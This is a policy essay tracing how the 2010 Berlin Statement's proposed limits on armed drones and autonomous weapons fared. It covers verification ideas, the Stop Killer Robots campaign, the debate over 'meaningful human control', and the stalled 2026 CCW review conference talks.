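The limit on numbers is the most important one for small drones, and it would be the hardest to get accepted. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Zelenskyy said in July 2026 that Ukraine was aiming for 20 million. Ten million a year is about 27,000 a day. Altmann had expected states to ask for thousands of light armed drones, perhaps tens of thousands, and wanted to allow them fewer. Even if many of its drones are unarmed, Ukraine could use up such an allowance within days or weeks.

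### Could anyone check the limits?

One of three obstacles Sparrow saw to such a treaty is that much of the research behind armed robots also has civilian uses, such as robot football and search-and-rescue machines. Restricting this research could cripple university departments. He argued that the treaties on chemical and biological weapons cope with the same problem, at least to some extent. Altmann and Sauer's simpler answer is to restrict what armies do rather than the technology, as states did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons but not lasers.

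Software is a more serious obstacle. Two drones with the same engines, sensors and weapons may have very different abilities, and engineers can develop a new program in simulation and install it later. But this is mainly a problem for the ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count aircraft, weigh them and look for bomb bays without reading any code. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a complete ban on armed uninhabited vehicles would be even easier to check, because a vehicle with weapons and no room for a crew is easy to recognise. In trying to be realistic, the Berlin signatories therefore chose rules that were harder to enforce than a complete ban.

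If remotely controlled weapons stay legal, inspectors need some way to tell whether a person really fired them. Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking this after the attack:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. The state keeps this recording.
2. A program turns the recording into a short code, called a hash, which would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the recording.
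3. A sealed device of publicly known design, which they call a "glass box", stores the hash and the time of the command. A second one on the weapon notes when it fires.
4. Inspectors collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. If they later suspect that a machine acted alone, they ask for the recording and check that it matches, and that the command came before the shot.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the recording since it was hashed, but the recording could have been false from the start. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove a particular person gave the command. A state could also hide weapons that it never registered. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann reply that the system only has to make cheating riskier than it is worth, and that inspections and intelligence would expose any programme large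 enough to be a strategic threat.

Drones that destroy themselves in the attack are harder to monitor. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests that they send their data to the control station just before they strike. He also thinks the extra cost would be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is easy to believe for a Reaper, but less so for cheap drones made by the million. Jamming a drone's link would also stop it from sending this evidence.

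The third obstacle was political. Sparrow thought the United States was so far ahead in 2009 that it had little reason to negotiate. He expected this to change once another country could fly a Predator-like drone over North America or keep an armed underwater drone off its coast. According to British Pugwash's record of his 2010 London talk, Altmann said the United States might also resist intrusive monitoring, but the alternative could be a less stable world. Neither had a way to make the United States care about that risk before it lost its lead.

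### Armed drones since 2010

In 2010 Altmann warned of new dangers once the American near-monopoly on armed drones ended, which it since has. By his count, only the United States, Britain, Israel and Iran seemed to have deployed them in 2013. In 2024 he estimated that about 40 countries possessed them, with about 30 producing or developing their own. Sparrow had expected rivals to challenge the American lead within two or three decades, partly because they could build drones from commercial parts. He was right about the parts, and if anything the challenge came sooner than he expected. He also predicted that enemies would attack the drones' radio links and that armies would respond by making drones more autonomous, as both sides have done in Ukraine.

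The founders were less successful at predicting which drones would matter. Their limits on range, payload and endurance were designed for aircraft like the Reaper. The German research review CNTR Monitor found that such drones succeeded at first in Ukraine but no longer play a role there, because they are too expensive for how easily they are shot down. Russia instead launches large numbers of cheap Iranian-designed Shaheds, which work like simple cruise missiles. Altmann also considered uncrewed boats a secondary concern in 2013, but Ukraine has since sunk Russian warships with them.

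How drones affect the decision to go to war is harder to judge. Russia invaded Ukraine with a large crewed army, so the biggest drone war so far did not begin because a government thought it could fight without casualties. No war is known to have started because the actions of two opposing drone fleets were misread, but that isn't very reassuring, since Altmann's scenario requires two well-equipped rivals in a crisis, and there have been few such encounters.

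### The treaties Altmann relied on

None of the three treaties at the centre of Altmann's proposals still works. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, NATO countries later did the same, and Altmann called the treaty defunct in 2024. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, and New START expired in February 2026.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Russia had offered to keep New START's limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal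 Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They did not agree on new limits.

The signatories had warned that armed robots would undermine existing arms control. Instead, governments abandoned the treaties over other disputes, in which drones were a side issue at most. This makes the Berlin limits harder to achieve, because Altmann had planned to add drones to existing ceilings and inspections. The more modest Vienna Document, under which European states exchange information about their major weapons each year, was still valid in 2024. Altmann proposed including remotely controlled weapons in a similar exchange, through which governments would learn what their neighbours had, but which would not limit those weapons.

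## What the later campaign and the United Nations talks kept and dropped

In 2011, Marchant and colleagues judged that ICRAC was small and lacked the momentum to produce a treaty, which was a fair assessment at the time. Within two years, ICRAC belonged to an international campaign. Larger organisations supplied the momentum, but they took up only some of what the Berlin signatories had asked for.

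### From ICRAC to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

According to Altmann and colleagues, Richard Moyes approached ICRAC early in its efforts to raise awareness. He had campaigned for the international bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and by 2013 he was managing partner of Article 36, a British disarmament group. He shared many of the founders' concerns and discussed them with other non-governmental organisations.

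Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how the group's concerns about autonomous weapons related to international humanitarian law, and the two began to work together. That October they met in New York with Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, an organisation of scientists. The six groups decided to campaign for a binding treaty against developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons".

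In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. Three days later the US Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons. In the founders' view, governments began to discuss the subject seriously at that point. The report almost certainly didn't cause the directive, because such a policy takes longer than three days to write.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023. The requirement resembles the Berlin principle but is much weaker, because the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. An officer who judges that a weapon will work properly in a certain area could meet the standard without approving any particular target.

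The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched at the British parliament on 23 April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, was due to ask the Human Rights Council for national moratoria on the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework.

### The two sets of demands

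The campaign's founding call contained one of the seven limits in the Berlin Statement.

| Berlin demand | Founding call, October 2012 | Campaign policy in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban autonomous weapons | Kept, for "fully autonomous weapons" | Partly kept, as new law to ensure human control over force |
| Limit the range and payload, endurance and number of remotely controlled weapons | Dropped | Absent |
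| Limit very small armed systems | Dropped | Absent |
| Ban nuclear arms on new robotic systems | Dropped as a separate demand | Absent |
| Ban robotic space weapons | Dropped as a separate demand | Absent |
| Leave decisions on non-lethal force to people | Not mentioned | Arguably covered by the word "force" |
| Make a person legally accountable | Not mentioned | Mainly an argument for a treaty |

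The nuclear and space demands partly survive. A treaty against autonomous weapons could cover a satellite that attacks others on its own. It would not cover a satellite steered into its target by a ground crew, or a nuclear-armed drone under remote control. The separate Berlin bans were meant to cover both.

The campaign's wording is broader than the diplomats' on non-lethal force. Stop Killer Robots says its policy is to call for new law to ensure human control over force, a term that could cover a robot that fires rubber bullets. States have spent years discussing "lethal autonomous weapon systems", so a government could argue that a machine built to incapacitate people falls outside the talks.

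Campaigners still cite accountability as a reason for a treaty. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) counted about 165 non-governmental organisations that wanted a pre-emptive ban, and listed a perceived lack of accountability among their concerns. The Berlin signatories had gone further and required a person to answer for each use of force.

Later campaigners have also raised issues that the signatories left out. Matthew Breay Bolton, a member of ICRAC, told diplomats at the United Nations in May 2025 that they had neglected help for victims. In the speech, published among ICRAC's *Statements* (2025), he asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and who would secure medical care for civilians injured by an armed drone. Weapons treaties had increasingly required such work over the previous three decades, but the Berlin Statement covered only who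 was to blame.

### Why the campaign left out drones

Altmann and colleagues report the narrower aim without explaining it. They hadn't changed their minds about drones, since they repeat in the same editorial that remotely controlled systems also raise concerns about peace and stability. They also describe a paper in which Altmann argued that a complete ban on new armed uninhabited vehicles might appeal even to the leading military powers if their leaders took a long enough view, though he conceded that this was unlikely in the short to medium term.

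The choice of partners is probably the main explanation. Human Rights Watch came to ICRAC with a question about humanitarian law, which puts few limits on how many drones a country owns or how far they fly. A drone crew can also obey that law even if its government's drones upset the balance of power. Moyes had previously campaigned against weapons that harm civilians, and these organisations knew how to win a treaty banning one kind of weapon for humanitarian reasons.

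It was also more practical to seek limits on autonomous weapons than on armed drones, because it is easier to persuade a government to give up a weapon that neither it nor its rivals have. Several governments already used armed drones and many others wanted them, while autonomous weapons were still mostly plans.

The choice of forum then made it harder to widen the aim again. Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty does not cover nuclear weapons and is poorly suited to limiting numbers of aircraft.

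The narrower aim has wide support. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Far fewer would probably support a limit on the endurance of their own drones. Altmann's proposals needed classes, weights and ceilings for each kind of aircraft, whereas campaigners can explain in one sentence why a machine shouldn't decide to kill someone.

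But in exchange, the campaign left out a large part of the problem. NPR reported in November 2026 that drones had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year, by the United Nations' count, and that people still controlled such weapons remotely. A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't have applied to most of those attacks. The Berlin Statement did call for limits on remotely controlled weapons, but those limits might not have prevented the attacks either, because humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and the parties to a civil war can buy drones from countries outside a treaty.

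The founders' concern with accidental war also faded. In his 2025 speech on security, Bolton urged diplomats to look beyond "traditional interpretations of security as strategic stability" to the safety of people and the environment. Strategic stability had been one of the main reasons for the Berlin workshop.

The campaign was probably right to start with autonomous weapons, because the wider programme would have had the same opponents and many more. But the campaign could have kept the limits on drones as a separate, later aim, and there is little sign that it did.

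### "Meaningful human control"

The Berlin signatories said machines must not "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, whereas campaigners now usually say people must keep "meaningful human control". Most accounts credit Article 36 with introducing that phrase into the debate in 2013. It still appears in the full title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross statement issued during the 2026 review conference, which calls on states to act now to preserve such control over the use of force.

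The Berlin wording allows officers to approve targets too quickly to check them, and the change to "meaningful control" helps address this. If software proposes 40 targets in ten minutes and an officer approves every one, the officer has 15 seconds for each. The attacks would probably fail a test of meaningful control, because nobody can check much about a target in that time. With the newer phrase, negotiators also don't have to settle whether a machine can "decide" anything.

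The disadvantage of "meaningful human control" is that "meaningful" has no agreed minimum. One government might require an officer to study live video of each target, while another might accept a general understanding of how the weapon behaves. The draft that the CCW's expert group discussed used an even looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is close to the Pentagon's language. A state that wants to keep its weapons can agree to this wording and later argue about what the context requires.

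The newer approach also permits some weapons that the Berlin principle would forbid. Edwards reports that Human Rights Watch called in 2025 for a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and for rules on other autonomous weapons. A machine that picks out and attacks tanks under human supervision could therefore be legal. The Berlin principle would have prohibited it unless negotiators made an exception.

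ICRAC has accepted this two-tier approach, which the Red Cross put forward. Asaro set out ICRAC's position at the United Nations in May 2025, in another speech that ICRAC published. He would allow autonomous attacks in limited cases, on things that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations. These attacks would need careful regulation so that people could supervise them safely. He would not allow a machine to attack a civilian object, even one that an army is using and may lawfully destroy, because a person must weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Asaro called this a moral judgement about values that aren't naturally numerical, and said that training a program to learn them from data would mean abandoning responsibility for them.

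Asaro would not let machines target people at all. A tank has people inside, so he had to explain why an autonomous attack on one is different. He said the attacker wants to remove a threat and accepts that the crew may die, while a machine programmed to hunt soldiers is meant to kill them. The distinction is open to doubt, because an infantryman with an anti-tank missile is also a threat, and someone who shoots him may also want only to stop him from firing. Asaro said in the same speech that any life lost to an algorithm's decision is taken arbitrarily, which would seem to include the lives of the tank crew.

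The rule is easier to defend on practical grounds. A machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian, and armies may accept a ban on hunting people more readily than one on all autonomous attacks. But it is a considerable retreat from the 2010 view that a person must make every decision to kill.

### How much the statement influenced the campaign

The documents establish that the Berlin Statement came first and that some specialists noticed it. Marchant and colleagues cited it as one of two recent calls for an international discussion. The other was a report by a United Nations human rights investigator, which recommended that states "urgently" address the legal, political, ethical and moral implications of lethal robots. The report reached the press in October 2010, about a month after the workshop. Such reports take time to write, so the investigator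 was probably working on the same problem independently.

ICRAC took part in the New York meeting and describes itself as a co-founder of the campaign, so its link to the campaign is well attested. The Berlin statement's link is much weaker. The founders recall that Human Rights Watch approached them about the issues they had raised, but they don't claim that the statement had persuaded anyone there. They mention only modest results from the workshop: several participants joined ICRAC, and the group decided to publish a special journal issue.

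The statement's limits on numbers, endurance and size were new, as was its list of decisions reserved for people, but none of these reached the campaign. The idea that survived, that machines must not decide to kill, was already in ICRAC's 2009 mission statement. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said in November 2026 that "machines should never be able to decide to kill". This is very close to the rule Gubrud argued for in Berlin, but many people could have said it without reading him, so it doesn't show that the statement influenced her.

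The campaign had other causes as well. The American forces had been publishing their plans for years, and Moyes and Human Rights Watch brought contacts and experience that ICRAC lacked. The statement's main contribution was probably indirect. In preparing and debating it, ICRAC gathered people who knew the subject and had worked through many of the objections, and these people were available when a larger organisation became interested.

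Even ICRAC gives the Berlin text little prominence now. Its About page links to other statements and reproduces the five points of 2009, with a note that all members endorse them. ICRAC therefore still formally proposes limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems and a ban on robot space weapons. Asaro chairs the group, Altmann is a vice-chair and Sharkey is emeritus chair.

### From the first talks to the 2026 conference

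The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a decision. After several years of informal meetings, a formal group of government experts met in Geneva in November 2017. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States paper for that meeting, called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons in armed conflict. The United States also wanted to discuss how autonomous functions might help armies apply that law.

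In 2023 states asked the experts to agree by consensus on what an instrument should contain, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. In the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch speaker called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The Netherlands chaired the group and produced successive drafts, known as the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

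The expert group had to report to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. In its paper of 4 November, which Edwards quotes, it argued that non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update, and that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate. It added that "appropriate use of autonomous functions can enhance the implementation" of existing law and reduce the risks to civilians.

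This resembles Arkin's argument, except that he expected the benefits in the future and the American officials claimed to see them already. Better guidance can help a missile hit the building its crew chose instead of the one next door. That is a good reason to allow automatic guidance, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should choose the building. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that only about a dozen states opposed a binding treaty. Campaigners also warned that if states waited, armies would shape the rules by what they did on the battlefield.

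In October, Oleg Postnikov, who heads the arms control department at the Russian foreign ministry, had told the news agency Interfax that Russia did not support "the efforts of radically minded states" that wanted an immediate ban. Kommersant also reported his remarks. According to a fuller summary by Monavista Daily, he thought existing law already contained many restrictions and saw insufficient grounds for more. He noted that Washington had changed its position and opposed discussing a ban at the United Nations. He criticised the idea of responsible military AI, which several Western countries promote and which he said imposes rules that suit only them. In response to positions like his, Hehir said states must not let Russia, or the few other governments blocking progress, "hold the future hostage".

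Russia held up the conference on its first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that advocates international law, and he plainly wanted a treaty. By his account the central sentence changed as follows:

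1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
2. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what such a protocol was.
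4. At around two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer stated whether the instrument would be binding.
5. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. NPR adds that the eventual rules could be legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might view it pessimistically. Elke Schwarz, a vice-chair of ICRAC, told Løvold's publication that it was a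 "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life".

Nakamitsu has a point, because the United States had wanted five years and a text that was certain not to bind anyone, but it got two years and left open whether the text would be binding. But the same states will decide that question by consensus, and a proposal with majority support lost its main verb in one night. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions, a binding protocol by 2028 is unlikely.

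Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997. Marchant and colleagues noted in 2011 that the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries had still not joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members and might embarrass some of the others. It would not be what the Berlin signatories called an "equitable" rule, because the countries most likely to build these weapons could go on building them.
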